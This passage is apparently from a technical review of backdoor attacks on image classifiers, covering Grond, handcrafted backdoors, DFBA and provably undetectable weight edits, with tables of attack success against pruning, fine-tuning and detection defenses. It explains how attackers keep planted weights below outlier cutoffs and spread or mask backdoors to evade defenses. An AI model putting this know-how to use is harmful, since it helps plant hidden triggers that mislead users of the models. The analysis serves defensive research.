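Suppose a layer has 64 channels. In one network, 63 of them have a UCLC of 1 and a single backdoor channel has a UCLC of 9. The mean is $72/64=1.125$ and the standard deviation is about 0.99, so the cutoff is about 4.10. The backdoor channel is far above the cutoff, so the attacker overwrites it. In another network, the backdoor uses eight channels with a UCLC of 2 each, and the other 56 have a UCLC of 1. The mean is still 1.125, but the standard deviation is only 0.33, so the cutoff is about 2.12 and all eight backdoor channels are below it.

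Each overwrite removes part of the backdoor, and the next epoch of training on poisoned images rebuilds it. If the same channel becomes an outlier again, the attacker overwrites it again. Over the 200 epochs of CIFAR-10 training, the overwrites keep destroying a backdoor that relies on one conspicuous channel, while one that relies on many moderate channels can accumulate. Xu and colleagues say that the backdoor neurons therefore spread across the whole network.

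The rule encourages this but does not force it. The eight channels in the example would pass even with a UCLC of 100 each, because their size also raises the mean and the standard deviation. If a share $p$ of the channels has one high value and the rest share a lower one, the high channels exceed the cutoff only when

$$1-p>3\sqrt{p(1-p)},$$

which means when $p$ is below one tenth. In a layer of 512 channels, 52 equally strong backdoor channels would be enough to escape. Channels in a real layer also vary naturally, so a backdoor could rely on a handful that sit near the top of the normal range. The overwriting therefore rules out isolated channels with extreme weights. Whether the backdoor then spreads widely is a separate question.

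The rule is also almost identical to CLP's, with the same cutoff and, on CIFAR-10, the same multiplier. A defender who runs CLP on a Grond network repeats a step the attacker has already taken up to 200 times. Resistance to CLP is therefore close to guaranteed, so resistance to the other defenses is better evidence of what the injection achieves.

### Results on CIFAR-10

The table compares Grond with BadNets, the simple patch attack, and Narcissus, the earlier attack that resisted pruning best. All three attacks use a ResNet-18 and a poisoning rate of 5%. The first three columns give attack success and the last gives Grond's clean accuracy, all in percent. Feature-shift tuning is Min and colleagues' method. I-BAU trains the network against perturbations that fool it, and BTI-DBF trains it against a reconstructed trigger.

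| Defense | BadNets | Narcissus | Grond | Grond's clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 99.64 | 98.04 | 93.43 |
| Fine-pruning | 71.71 | 96.54 | 99.73 | 93.09 |
| ANP | 1.06 | 49.18 | 94.01 | 91.43 |
| CLP | 49.02 | 97.82 | 87.89 | 93.29 |
| RNP | 13.82 | 94.59 | 85.22 | 91.83 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 43.96 | 92.91 | 94.28 | 91.75 |
| FT-SAM | 2.84 | 23.98 | 80.07 | 92.02 |
| I-BAU | 97.48 | 51.74 | 93.92 | 90.39 |
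| Feature-shift tuning | 13.10 | 54.22 | 99.92 | 93.27 |
| BTI-DBF | 13.12 | 98.11 | 99.00 | 91.88 |

No defense brings Grond's attack success below 80%, and no other attack in the comparison comes close to that. But Grond's advantage is smallest against pruning, where spreading the trigger should help most. Its attack success averages 91.71% over the four pruning methods, compared with 84.53% for Narcissus. Over the five fine-tuning methods, the averages are 93.44% and 64.19%. Nearly all of the pruning gap comes from ANP, and Narcissus does better than Grond against both CLP and RNP. Narcissus does not control the weights. Its trigger, like Grond's, is a perturbation optimized toward the target class, with a limit of 16 instead of 8.

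Grond lowers clean accuracy slightly, but Xu and colleagues report two figures for the undefended network. Its clean accuracy is 93.43% in their main results and 94.16% in a later experiment, before noise is added to the weights. Attack success is 98.04% in both. A benign ResNet-18 reaches 94.76% in the later experiment, so the loss is either 1.33 or 0.60 percentage points. The injection accounts for little of this loss. The same trigger without injection gave 93.86% clean accuracy and 98.61% attack success.

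An attacker can recover some clean accuracy by poisoning fewer images. At a poisoning rate of 0.5%, or 250 images, Xu and colleagues report 94.36% clean accuracy and 92.91% attack success, which fell to 76.92% after FT-SAM. They also attacked a traffic-sign classifier and a classifier for 200 ImageNet classes, using lower poisoning rates because each class makes up a smaller share of the data. On the ImageNet classes, attack success started at 94.11% and stayed at 87.75% or higher after FT-SAM, I-BAU or CLP. On traffic signs, where the trigger was twice as strong, FT-SAM reduced attack success from 95.36% to 71.84%, while the other two defenses left it above 93%.

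### Detecting the backdoor instead of removing it

A defender who cannot remove a backdoor may still be able to detect it and reject the network. Xu and colleagues trained 20 Grond networks at each of three poisoning rates and ran five detectors on them. Neural Cleanse flagged 5 of the 20 at a poisoning rate of 5% and only 1 at 0.5%. BTI-DBF flagged between 3 and 5. FeatureRE, which searches for a trigger in the latent representation, flagged none. Xu and colleagues do not compare these counts with the number of clean networks the same detectors would flag, so even the 5 networks flagged by Neural Cleanse may be no more than its false-alarm rate would produce.

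Two other methods, Scale-Up and IBD-PSC, examine each incoming image. Scale-Up increases the image's pixel values, while IBD-PSC scales up the network's parameters. Both rely on the fact that triggered images tend to keep their predicted class under this scaling. Such detectors are commonly measured by AUC, the probability that a random triggered image is rated more suspicious than a random clean one, which is 0.5 for guessing. At a poisoning rate of 5%, IBD-PSC scored 0.9996 against BadNets and 0.57 against Grond.

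At lower poisoning rates, however, IBD-PSC's AUC fell to 0.06 and 0.11. Xu and colleagues correctly count these as failures of the detector as designed. But an AUC of 0.06 means that triggered images almost always looked less suspicious than clean ones, so their predictions were unusually unstable. Reversing the score would raise the AUC to 0.94, although a defender would have to know in advance which direction to use, and neither works well at a 5% poisoning rate. Still, at low poisoning rates the backdoor leaves a clear signal in the network's output, regardless of whether the weights reveal it.

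The last defense, confusion training, needs the poisoned data. The defender trains a network on that data while also feeding it clean images with random labels, which destroys the link between a picture's content and its class. Any training image that this network still labels correctly probably contains a trigger. At the 5% poisoning rate used in the main results, the method detected 2,499 of Grond's 2,500 poisoned images and wrongly flagged 671 of the 47,500 clean ones. At 2.5%, it detected only 115 of 1,250 and wrongly flagged 7,220 clean images. A user who receives a finished model has no training data to screen, so this defense matters mainly if the attacker releases the data too.

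### Pruning with the true trigger

None of these defenders knows the trigger. Pruning by TAC, computed with the true trigger, had erased each of ten earlier attacks with little harm to the model. Xu and colleagues ran the same test on Grond, using the 512 neurons in the last block of ResNet-18. Removing the neurons with high TAC lowered clean accuracy, and the plot of TAC values had few prominent peaks.

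Xu and colleagues take this as support for their claim that Grond spreads the backdoor over more neurons. The test does show that, in this layer, a defender can't separate the backdoor from the clean task by how strongly neurons react to the trigger. But the pruning-aware attack of 2018 would also pass the test while using only a few shared neurons. If Grond's trigger works partly by exciting the neurons that recognize birds, then pruning by TAC removes the network's ability to recognize birds, and accuracy falls no matter how many neurons the backdoor uses. The flat TAC plot is better evidence of spreading, since a backdoor on five shared neurons should still produce five peaks. Both results concern one late layer, so neither would reveal a compact detector for the trigger in an earlier layer, although the injection also acts on earlier layers.

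In a second test, aimed at the injection itself, Xu and colleagues added random noise to the weights and biases of the batch normalization layers, which rescale each channel's output. With noise of up to 0.5 in either direction, clean accuracy fell to 84.30% for Grond and 82.43% for a benign network, while Grond's attack success rose to 99.74%. The Grond network held up slightly better than the benign one, whereas ANP depends on backdoored networks breaking down sooner under noise. However, ANP optimizes its noise to do the most harm. Random noise partly cancels out, so a backdoor that relied on a few strong neurons might survive it too.

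*SoK* (2025), a review of how researchers evaluate backdoor defenses, lists Grond as stealthy in its inputs, latent representations and parameters. Stealthy here means that the backdoor is hard to find, so the listing doesn't show how many neurons it needs.

### What the injection adds to the trigger

Grond's resistance could come from the trigger, the injection, or their combination. Xu and colleagues trained two architectures with and without the injection, keeping the universal pattern in both cases. The table gives attack success in percent.

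| Network | Injection | No defense | CLP | FT-SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | No | 98.61 | 3.97 | 51.77 |
| ResNet-18 | Yes | 98.04 | 87.89 | 80.07 |
| InceptionNeXt | No | 96.81 | 96.57 | 2.37 |
| InceptionNeXt | Yes | 96.86 | 96.87 | 92.02 |

The injection helps against different defenses in different networks. In ResNet-18, the attack needs it to survive CLP, as one would expect from an attack trained on CLP's own rule. Against FT-SAM, the trigger alone keeps about half of its success. In InceptionNeXt, a newer convolutional network, CLP has no effect with or without the injection, but FT-SAM removes the backdoor almost completely unless the attacker uses the injection. This FT-SAM result is the best evidence for the injection, because the attacker never trained against FT-SAM. According to Xu and colleagues, the injection works here because FT-SAM mostly corrects neurons with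 unusually large weights, and the injection leaves none.

Xu and colleagues also tested the older AdvDoor attack with the same trigger and target class as Grond but no injection. On CIFAR-10, AdvDoor's attack success fell from 100% to 28.83% after ANP, 44.60% after RNP and 1.23% after FT-SAM, all far below Grond's. On the 200 ImageNet classes, however, it was still 100% after CLP and 98.90% after FT-SAM, and only I-BAU lowered it much, to 61.31%. The two attacks are not matched in these tests, because AdvDoor used a poisoning rate of 5% and Grond used 0.25%. But on ImageNet the trigger can evidently resist two of the three defenses without any control of the weights.

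The opposite experiment keeps the injection and changes the trigger. Xu and colleagues shrank a picture of a car to 8 by 8 pixels and pasted it onto training images. With correct labels and "airplane" as the target, the attack success rate was 94.42% before any defense, 93.50% after CLP and 31.37% after FT-SAM. Three variants with other targets or altered labels also resisted CLP, but FT-SAM reduced their success rates to between 7% and 12%. The injection therefore helps even a backdoor with a plain pasted picture as its trigger survive CLP, the defense it imitates, but resisting FT-SAM also requires the optimized trigger.

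Xu and colleagues also added the injection to ten earlier attacks, and attack success after pruning with ANP rose for all of them. The gains were large for BadNets, Blend, AdvDoor, Narcissus and Adap-blend, and small for WaNet, IAD and Bpp, which reduces the number of colors in the image. Clean accuracy and attack success before pruning generally stayed about the same. This is useful evidence because ANP measures sensitivity to noise, while the injection uses only weights. BadNets has a fixed patch that shares nothing with the target class, so its improvement can't come from the trigger's design.

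Xu and colleagues suggest that WaNet, IAD and Bpp gain little because they barely change the image and so need a few prominent features inside the network to turn a small change into a large effect. That can't be the full explanation, because Grond's trigger is also faint. Grond more likely has an advantage because its pattern pushes the image toward features that the network already uses for birds, so the later layers amplify it without special channels. A slight warp of the image doesn't push toward any particular features, so the network has to learn channels that amplify it.

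Keeping the labels correct also seems to help, though the results are erratic. When Xu and colleagues took poisoned images from all classes and relabeled them as birds, attack success without a defense rose to 100%. After FT-SAM, it was 0% at a poisoning rate of 5%, 46.97% at 1% and 99.04% at 0.5%. They attribute the weakness to the relabeling, which teaches the network to disregard what the picture contains. At 0.5%, however, the relabeled version resisted FT-SAM better than the standard one. After CLP, attack success was 100%, 40.83% and 97.03% at the same three rates, with no consistent trend. Swings this large suggest that results vary a lot between training runs, and that small differences elsewhere in the comparison mean little.

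### Does the trigger need a backdoor at all?

An attacker can also fool a network that has no backdoor by making small pixel changes, which is called an evasion attack. Xu (2025), in the dissertation *No Time to Spare*, argues that evasion and backdoor attacks overlap considerably. Grond has elements of both, because the attacker optimizes its trigger on a clean surrogate until the surrogate classifies triggered images as "bird". The same pattern may therefore fool other clean networks to some extent. If it does, part of Grond's attack success does not come from a backdoor, and no defense that looks for backdoor neurons could remove that part.

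The simplest way to check whether a network learns anything from the poisoned images is to apply the trigger to a network trained without them. Xu and colleagues had such a benign network in their experiment with random noise, but they list only its clean accuracy and leave its attack success blank. The remaining evidence is indirect, and most of it indicates that the network does learn something from the poisoned images.

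Results from two defended networks suggest that Grond's trigger depends mainly on the planted backdoor rather than on a network's ordinary weaknesses. On the ResNet-18 trained without injection, CLP reduced the trigger's success from 98.61% to 3.97% and left 91.15% clean accuracy. On InceptionNeXt, FT-SAM left 2.37% attack success and 87.06% clean accuracy. If the trigger worked mainly through ordinary weaknesses, it should have kept fooling these networks, unless the defenses repaired those weaknesses too. An independent test also supports this. Tajalli and colleagues trained Grond on ten ImageNet classes with 0.3% of the data poisoned, and it succeeded only 1.81% of the time.

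Adversarial training provides another piece. It is the standard protection against evasion attacks, and Xu and colleagues applied it to Grond on ResNet-18. Accuracy under a PGD attack rose from 3.82% to 62.24%, so the network had become much harder to fool in the ordinary way. Grond's attack success fell only from 98.04% to 89.69%. (On DenseNet121 it fell further, from 81.07% to 64.30%.)

These two ResNet-18 figures are hard to reconcile. If the trigger makes the model classify 89.69% of images as birds, a change of 8 or less per pixel is enough to misclassify at least about 80% of the test set. Accuracy under the worst change of that size is then at most about 20%, not 62.24%. Either the PGD attack had a smaller limit, or it failed to find an existing perturbation. In the second case, the network's response to the trigger is separate from the weaknesses that gradient search finds, as one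 would expect of a learned backdoor.

Other results suggest that the trigger relies partly on what the network learned for the ordinary task. Xu and colleagues argue that confusion training failed because random labels destroy the network's knowledge of birds, which the trigger depends on. But confusion training worked almost perfectly at a poisoning rate of 5%. Perhaps the network learns the pattern as a separate signal when it appears in half of all bird pictures, and relies more on existing bird features when the pattern is rare.

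Xu and colleagues also tried to separate clean and backdoor features in the latent representation by learning a mask over it. For WaNet, IAD and Bpp, one part of the representation was strongly tied to wrong predictions. This link was much weaker for Grond. It was also much weaker for AdvDoor and Narcissus, which have optimized triggers but no adversarial backdoor injection, so Grond's inconspicuous representations are at least partly due to its trigger.

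The most likely explanation combines the two mechanisms. Clean training gives the network some tendency to classify the pattern as a bird, and poisoned training strengthens that tendency until the network almost always does so. Without the injection, poisoned training does this by enlarging a few channels, which CLP can find, whereas with the injection it has to strengthen many existing paths a little. The backdoor would then be both shared with the clean task and spread out, but no experiment so far has measured how much each mechanism contributes to the attack's success.

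### Networks in which Grond fails

Nearly all the results so far come from ResNet-18. Xu and colleagues also attacked four other convolutional networks on CIFAR-10. They tested two triggers on each network, one optimized on a ResNet-18 and one on the network's own architecture. The table gives attack success in percent.

| Network | Trigger optimized on | No defense | FT-SAM | I-BAU | Feature-shift tuning |
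|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | ResNet-18 | 95.31 | 78.42 | 14.53 | 92.68 |
| VGG16 | VGG16 | 90.10 | 95.14 | 76.51 | 90.58 |
| DenseNet121 | ResNet-18 | 95.62 | 23.88 | 48.14 | 88.94 |
| DenseNet121 | DenseNet121 | 81.07 | 16.91 | 54.76 | 71.29 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | ResNet-18 | 96.23 | 71.07 | 95.41 | 97.67 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | EfficientNet-B0 | 92.61 | 71.17 | 92.13 | 68.72 |
| InceptionNeXt-Tiny | ResNet-18 | 91.83 | 2.17 | 91.67 | 3.82 |
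| InceptionNeXt-Tiny | InceptionNeXt-Tiny | 96.24 | 90.14 | 97.21 | 97.29 |

Xu and colleagues count an attack as defeated when its success rate falls below 60%. This happens in 7 of these 24 cases, usually with little loss of clean accuracy. FT-SAM lowers DenseNet121's clean accuracy by about 1.3 points and does not lower InceptionNeXt-Tiny's. I-BAU lowers VGG16's by 2.6 points.

The failures on VGG16 and InceptionNeXt-Tiny disappear when the attacker optimizes the trigger on the same architecture as the network under attack. A supply-chain attacker chooses the network and can always do this, so the failures are little guide to the danger of a careful attack, though they help explain the mechanism. Two InceptionNeXt-Tiny networks went through the same injection, and both responded to their triggers more than 91% of the time before any defense. FT-SAM reduced that rate to 2.17% for the trigger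 optimized on ResNet-18, but left it at 90.14% for the one optimized on InceptionNeXt-Tiny. The backdoor's survival depended on how well the trigger suited features that this architecture learns anyway. Xu and colleagues suspect that the network's large convolution filters make a pattern from ResNet-18 a poor fit.

DenseNet121 is a more serious problem for the attacker because FT-SAM removes most of the backdoor with either trigger. The trigger from DenseNet121's own architecture does slightly worse than the other. In a DenseNet, each layer passes its output directly to all later layers in the same block, so a single channel's weights may not reflect its total influence well. UCLC might therefore be less suitable for finding the channels to overwrite, but Xu and colleagues did not investigate the cause.

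### Larger networks and transformers

In an appendix, Xu and colleagues extend Grond to ResNet101 and to two families of transformers, ViT and Swin. Transformers process an image as a sequence of patches and use attention heads to determine which patches influence one another. They lack the convolutional channels for which UCLC is defined, so Xu and colleagues treat each attention head as a neuron and use the largest singular value of its weight matrix, which is the most the matrix can stretch a vector. If a head's value exceeds its layer's cutoff, the attacker multiplies the head's weights by 0.5 instead of replacing them with an average.

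The results look stronger than those for ResNet-18. On CIFAR-10, attack success was at least 98.80% in all five networks before any defense, and at least 97.53% after plain fine-tuning, FT-SAM or feature-shift tuning. In the four transformers trained on 200 ImageNet classes, it was between 89.46% and 98.36% before any defense, and no defense brought it below 85.35%. Xu and colleagues conjecture that backdoors are easier to hide in larger networks.

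Several differences make the comparison uncertain. The trigger for the transformers was twice as strong, with a limit of 16 per pixel. The transformers were also weak classifiers on CIFAR-10, with clean accuracy between 78.92% and 83.08%, and a poorly trained network may be easier to mislead with a perturbation. All three defenses rely on fine-tuning, so the test doesn't measure the effect of pruning attention heads. Xu and colleagues also didn't train these transformers without the injection. On ImageNet, AdvDoor kept nearly all of its success after FT-SAM with no injection, and the same could be true here. The ResNet101 result is easier to interpret because that network uses the original channel rule and has 93.75% clean accuracy. After FT-SAM, the attack success rate was 99.04% on ResNet101, compared with 80.07% on the much smaller ResNet-18.

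## Backdoors written directly into the weights

Grond's attacker trains the backdoor into the network and corrects the weights during training. A supply-chain attacker can also edit the weights of a trained network directly. This attacker chooses which neurons carry the backdoor and can select them to evade particular defenses.

### Handcrafted backdoors

Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2022), in *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, start from a clean pretrained network. Many of its neurons respond to arbitrary patterns and have little influence on the output. The attacker picks neurons that already react somewhat to the trigger and can be removed without reducing accuracy, then strengthens their reaction and connects them to the target class. This involves 3% to 10% of the neurons in the fully connected layers, which do the final classification, or about 8 to 26 neurons in a layer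 of 256.

Hong and colleagues make the other choices to evade specific defenses. To pass outlier checks, they keep every altered weight below the largest weight already in its layer. To survive pruning, they avoid convolutional filters that are inactive on clean images, run the pruning defense themselves, and switch to other filters if it removes the edited ones. To survive fine-tuning, they make the chosen fully connected neurons nearly dormant on clean images, so that further training on such images barely changes them.

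The last two choices conflict, because pruning removes dormant neurons first. The attack still survives fine-pruning because that defense disables convolutional filters, while the dormant neurons are in the fully connected layers. Hong and colleagues did not test the attack against a defender who also prunes those layers.

They attacked classifiers for handwritten digits, house numbers, CIFAR-10 and faces. Clean accuracy fell by at most 3 points. An attacker needs 50 to 250 images and no access to the training data. The editing takes a few minutes for small networks and about an hour for the large face network. The table gives the range of attack success across networks and triggers, in percent. The defender prunes, adds noise or clips large weights until clean accuracy has dropped by 5%, and fine-tunes for five epochs.

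| Defense | Handcrafted backdoor | Poisoned backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96–100 | 93–100 |
| Fine-tuning | 88–100 | 82–100 |
| Fine-pruning | 81–96 | 69–98 |
| Random noise in the weights | 98–100 | not reported |
| Clipping large weights | 86–100 | not reported |

The handcrafted backdoor survives every defense here, but so does the ordinary poisoned one wherever the two are compared. After fine-pruning, the handcrafted version does 9 to 27 points better on house numbers and 5 to 17 points worse on CIFAR-10, so designing the backdoor around pruning gave no consistent advantage over poisoning. Attack success stays above 98% under noise but not under clipping, although Hong and colleagues' summary gives that figure for both.

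To check for outliers, Hong and colleagues plotted the weights of the network in which they had altered the largest share of weights. The distribution in each layer followed the same bell curve as in a clean network. The check covers individual weights, while CLP combines all the weights of a channel, so a channel with many moderately large weights could pass the outlier check and fail CLP. Hong and colleagues tested neither CLP nor ANP.

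Handcrafting avoids some side effects of poisoning, which often makes a network respond to patterns the attacker never intended as triggers. In fully connected networks, patterns that Hong and colleagues reconstructed from poisoned models worked as triggers 44% to 97% of the time, while those from handcrafted models worked at most 19% of the time. In convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, there was almost no difference. Hong and colleagues also evaded Neural Cleanse on handwritten digits by using a larger trigger. With a checkerboard larger than 12 by 12 pixels, the detection rate fell to 10% and attack success stayed above 98%.

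### One neuron per layer

DFBA (*Data Free Backdoor Attacks*, Cao and colleagues, 2024) takes the opposite approach. Xu and colleagues describe it as a path made of one neuron in each layer except the output layer. The attacker needs neither data nor retraining. Xu and colleagues included DFBA in their 2025 comparison on ResNet-18 and CIFAR-10. All figures are in percent.

| Defense | Clean accuracy | Attack success |
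|---|---|---|
| None | 88.99 | 100 |
| Fine-pruning | 86.85 | 0.03 |
| ANP | 88.96 | 9.55 |
| CLP | 88.96 | 9.57 |
| RNP | 88.96 | 0.90 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 86.68 | 10.10 |
| FT-SAM | 86.03 | 5.24 |
| I-BAU | 85.48 | 100 |
| Feature-shift tuning | 82.76 | 57.62 |
| BTI-DBF | 84.49 | 100 |

All four pruning methods defeat the attack, as expected when so few neurons carry it. ANP, CLP and RNP lower clean accuracy by only 0.03 points, so they probably remove little besides the planted path. I-BAU and BTI-DBF, which retrain the network, lower its accuracy by 3.5 and 4.5 points, and the backdoor still works every time.

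A concentrated backdoor is therefore easy to remove with a method that singles out the right neurons, but can be impossible to remove with one that never affects them. The perturbations that I-BAU trains on may never activate the planted neurons, in which case retraining leaves them unchanged. By that reasoning, plain fine-tuning should also have failed, but it cut attack success to 10.10%. Fine-tuning may have changed the neurons around the path, or shrunk the planted weights through weight decay, which slightly reduces all weights at each step, even those with no gradient. Xu and colleagues do not investigate why the two methods' results differ.

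The clean accuracy of 88.99% is the lowest of the 12 attacks compared; the others range from 92.74% to 95.23%. Xu and colleagues do not give the network's accuracy before the edit, so it is unclear how much the attack itself lowered it.

Work from November 2026 places backdoors for AI agents in dormant neurons too, even though pruning examines those first.

### A change hidden under random noise

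Handcrafted backdoors evade particular defenses, but a new defense may still find them. Two papers from May 2026 describe backdoors designed to evade every efficient detector. Both build on a 2022 proof by Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir that such backdoors exist, but the proof covers only networks with a single hidden layer and random weights.

*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to pretrained image classifiers. The method edits only the fully connected layers at the end of the network, so that they respond strongly when the latent representation moves in one secret direction. The trigger is a faint pattern optimized to move it that way. The method also adds random noise to the edited weights to mask the change.

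Their proof relies on a statistical problem, sparse PCA detection. Someone receives $t$ samples of $d$ numbers each and must decide which of two distributions they came from:

$$\mathcal{N}(0,I_d)\qquad\text{or}\qquad\mathcal{N}(0,\,I_d+\theta vv^{\top})$$

The first set of samples is pure noise. The second has extra variance $\theta$ along a hidden direction $v$, and only $k$ of the $d$ entries of $v$ are nonzero. Trying every set of $k$ entries would take far too long, and researchers believe that no efficient algorithm exists when $\theta$ is small enough. In the backdoored network, each sample is the change in one edited neuron's incoming weights.

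In plain words, the theorem is that no efficient algorithm can reliably tell the backdoored network from a reference network that received only the noise. This holds even if the algorithm reads all the weights and its designer knows how the attack works. The measure is the detector's advantage, the difference between the share of backdoored networks it flags and the share of reference networks it flags. The theorem states that this advantage shrinks toward zero as the layers get wider. It assumes that sparse PCA detection really is hard, that the number of edited layers is fixed, and that the hidden signal is weak enough:

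$$\theta=o\!\left(k\sqrt{\frac{\log d}{t}}\right)$$

A separate argument shows that the reference network is clean, assuming that the original network classifies nearly all inputs by a clear margin and that the noise is too small to overcome that margin. In the experiments, the original and reference networks agreed on 97.17% to 99.97% of test images.

The theorem leaves open whether a defender could notice the noise. In *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, published the same month, Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026) object that ordinary training would not produce the reference network. A detector that flagged all networks with such noise would catch the backdoored ones. Flagging a reference network counts as an error under the theorem, but such errors would do a defender little harm if honest suppliers never add this noise. Choudhary and colleagues anticipate this objection, arguing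 that a sound detector has to judge a network by its behavior, and that the reference behaves like the original. That is a reasonable definition of a clean network, but a cautious platform could still reject weights that look tampered with.

There is also a large gap between the theorem and the networks that Choudhary and colleagues tested, for which they report values of $\theta$ between 128 and 1,164 times $k$. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, $d$ is 512, $k$ is 22 and $t$ is 10, so the expression in brackets above is about 17, while $\theta$ is at least 9,200. The theorem limits how fast $\theta$ may grow with the width of the layer, but not its value at a particular width, so these results don't contradict it. For the same reason, the theorem gives no assurance about a network this small. At that strength, the planted change in a typical edited neuron is about four times as large as all the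 noise in its weights. A defender with the original weights, which the proof allows, could subtract them and see the change.

The table shows percentages averaged over ten runs. The last column is attack success after 20 epochs of fine-tuning on a clean set about 1% the size of the training data.

| Network and data | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after | Attack success | After fine-tuning |
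|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNet, CIFAR-10 | 80.2 | 74.1 | 99.5 | above 99 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 86.8 | 78.3 | 93.5 | 40.3 |
| ViT, CIFAR-10 | 97.5 | 97.3 | 99.6 | above 99 |
| ConvNet, house numbers | 91.1 | 85.2 | 75.5 | 71.1 |
| ResNet-18, house numbers | 94.3 | 85.2 | 80.4 | 3.1 |
| ViT, house numbers | 96.9 | 95.5 | 95.5 | 63.6 |
| ConvNet, traffic signs | 88.7 | 80.8 | 75.0 | 4.9 |
| ResNet-18, traffic signs | 94.4 | 87.4 | 60.8 | 21.9 |
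| ViT, traffic signs | 98.0 | 97.6 | 70.8 | 56.2 |

The attack works best on the vision transformers, where it lowers clean accuracy by at most 1.4 points. In the six convolutional networks it lowers accuracy by about 6 to 9 points, while the noise alone reduces it by at most 0.24. A defender who knew what accuracy to expect could therefore often tell the backdoored network from the reference by running a test set. For very wide layers, the theorem rules out efficient detectors of this kind. Attack success on traffic signs also varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of 24 to 29 points.

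Existing detectors did poorly, with an average advantage of 0.14 for Neural Cleanse, 0.01 for FeatureRE and 0.21 for UNICORN, which searches for triggers in both pixels and latent features. FeatureRE classified nearly every network of a given type the same way, so its result carries little information. UNICORN reached an advantage of 0.5 in two of the nine settings, but each setting had only ten pairs of networks.

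Choudhary and colleagues report no tests of pruning, fine-pruning, clipping or added noise. How well the backdoor would survive pruning depends on which version the attacker uses. In the version the theorem describes most directly, the secret direction involves about $\sqrt{d}$ neurons of the latent layer, or 22 of 512 in ResNet-18. That backdoor is fairly concentrated, and it is protected because nobody can tell which 22 neurons matter. In the version used in the experiments, the direction has few nonzero entries only after the coordinate axes are rotated, so it involves much of the layer's actual neurons. The tested backdoors are therefore both masked and spread out, but the proof covers only the masking.

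### A direction the network already has

Eggen and colleagues use structure that training has already produced instead of an artificial reference network. A classifier that distinguishes deer from horses must have a direction in its latent space that separates the two. The attacker finds such a direction with a small set of images and amplifies it in the weights just before the output. An optimized trigger then moves images of one source class across the boundary into the target class.

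Eggen and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that for suitable settings no practical test can tell from a single set of weights whether the attacker has amplified a direction, even if the tester knows the direction and the strength of the change. The 2022 proof does not carry over because trained weights do not follow a known distribution and the direction is not random. The conjecture assumes that the user has no clean version of the network and cannot train one. Eggen and colleagues acknowledge that they have no well-defined range for how strong the change may be.

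They tested ResNet18 and ViT on CIFAR-10 and three medical image datasets (blood cells, skin lesions and tissue). Across 16 combinations of network and classes, attack success was between 85% and 100%. Clean accuracy fell by at most 3 points for ViT and 9 for ResNet18. The table shows eight of the 16 combinations, with all figures in percent. The first column of figures shows how often the same trigger fools the clean network. The last three show attack success after defenses that were allowed to reduce clean accuracy by up to 5%.

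| Network, source and target class | Clean network | Backdoored | Pruning | Clipping | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, basophil to eosinophil | 19 | 96 | 100 | 73 | 89 |
| ResNet18, erythroblast to basophil | 49 | 90 | 66 | 54 | 55 |
| ResNet18, ship to truck | 33 | 93 | 93 | 92 | 85 |
| ResNet18, lymphocytes to debris | 27 | 88 | 99 | 35 | 68 |
| ViT, basophil to eosinophil | 0 | 89 | 75 | 92 | 93 |
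| ViT, lymphocyte to monocyte | 25 | 98 | 44 | 78 | 71 |
| ViT, automobile to truck | 91 | 95 | 95 | 95 | 93 |
| ViT, basal cell carcinoma to melanoma | 88 | 99 | 99 | 81 | 74 |

These results need to be compared with the trigger's effect on the clean network, because the trigger is partly an evasion attack. Editing the weights adds only 4 points to that effect for automobiles and trucks, but 89 for basophils in ViT. The median gain over all 16 combinations is 41 points.

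Clipping or noise sometimes removes most of what the edit adds to the trigger's success rate. Clipping reduces the attack's success rate on lymphocytes in ResNet18 from 88% to 35%, close to the 27% that the trigger reaches on a clean network. Clipping and noise each bring the rate for erythroblasts within 6 points of the clean figure, and the rate for basal cell carcinoma below it. In many other cases, however, pruning, clipping and noise achieve little. Eggen and colleagues conclude that no defense neutralizes the backdoor without making the network unusable, which is too strong if judged by how much of the edit's effect remains. They also report that the backdoor survived five epochs of fine-tuning or fine-pruning, and show this as curves for one of the blood-cell networks.

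Neural Cleanse missed the backdoor in all 16 combinations, but this is weak evidence because Neural Cleanse is not designed for triggers that work on only one source class.

Once the attacker has merged the change into the output layer, the earlier layers are identical to those of the clean network. The same is true of the ResNet-18 and ViT networks of Choudhary and colleagues, where the output layer is the only fully connected one. A defender who prunes hidden neurons will therefore find none that the attacker planted. The trigger works through features the network learned for its ordinary task, and the edit changes how much those features count toward the target class. Removing them could stop the attack but would also harm classification, much as in the pruning-aware attack of 2018.

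### Undetectable and unremovable

A backdoor is undetectable if nobody can tell the network that contains it from a clean one. It is unremovable if nobody can disable it without ruining the network. Neither property implies the other. For example, an undetectable backdoor may still be removable, because a user can prune or fine-tune every model they download without deciding which ones are suspect.

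The theorem of Choudhary and colleagues covers only detection, and their fine-tuning results show that it implies little about removal. They used the same construction in all nine settings, yet fine-tuning nearly eliminated the backdoor from ResNet-18 on house numbers and left it intact in two of the CIFAR-10 networks. They conclude that researchers should put more effort into methods that neutralize backdoors without finding them.

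It is still harder to confirm that an undetectable backdoor has been removed, because clean accuracy recovers whether or not the backdoor is gone. In the ConvNet on CIFAR-10, one epoch of fine-tuning raised clean accuracy from 74.1% to 79.1%, close to the original 80.2%, while attack success stayed above 99%. A user who saw only the clean accuracy would have good reason to think the repair had worked.

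The reverse case, a backdoor that resists removal but can be detected, is less dangerous because the user can reject the model. DFBA comes close to this case after I-BAU, since CLP can still locate the planted channels from the weights.

Hong and colleagues expect that no defense will ever find or remove every backdoor in an arbitrary network, just as no tool can find all malicious code in a compiled program. They suggest that suppliers should instead prove cryptographically that they trained the network as the customer prescribed, so that the customer would not have to search the weights. In 2022, however, there was no efficient way to produce such a proof for a large network.

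## What the attacks cost, and whether the backdoor is really spread out

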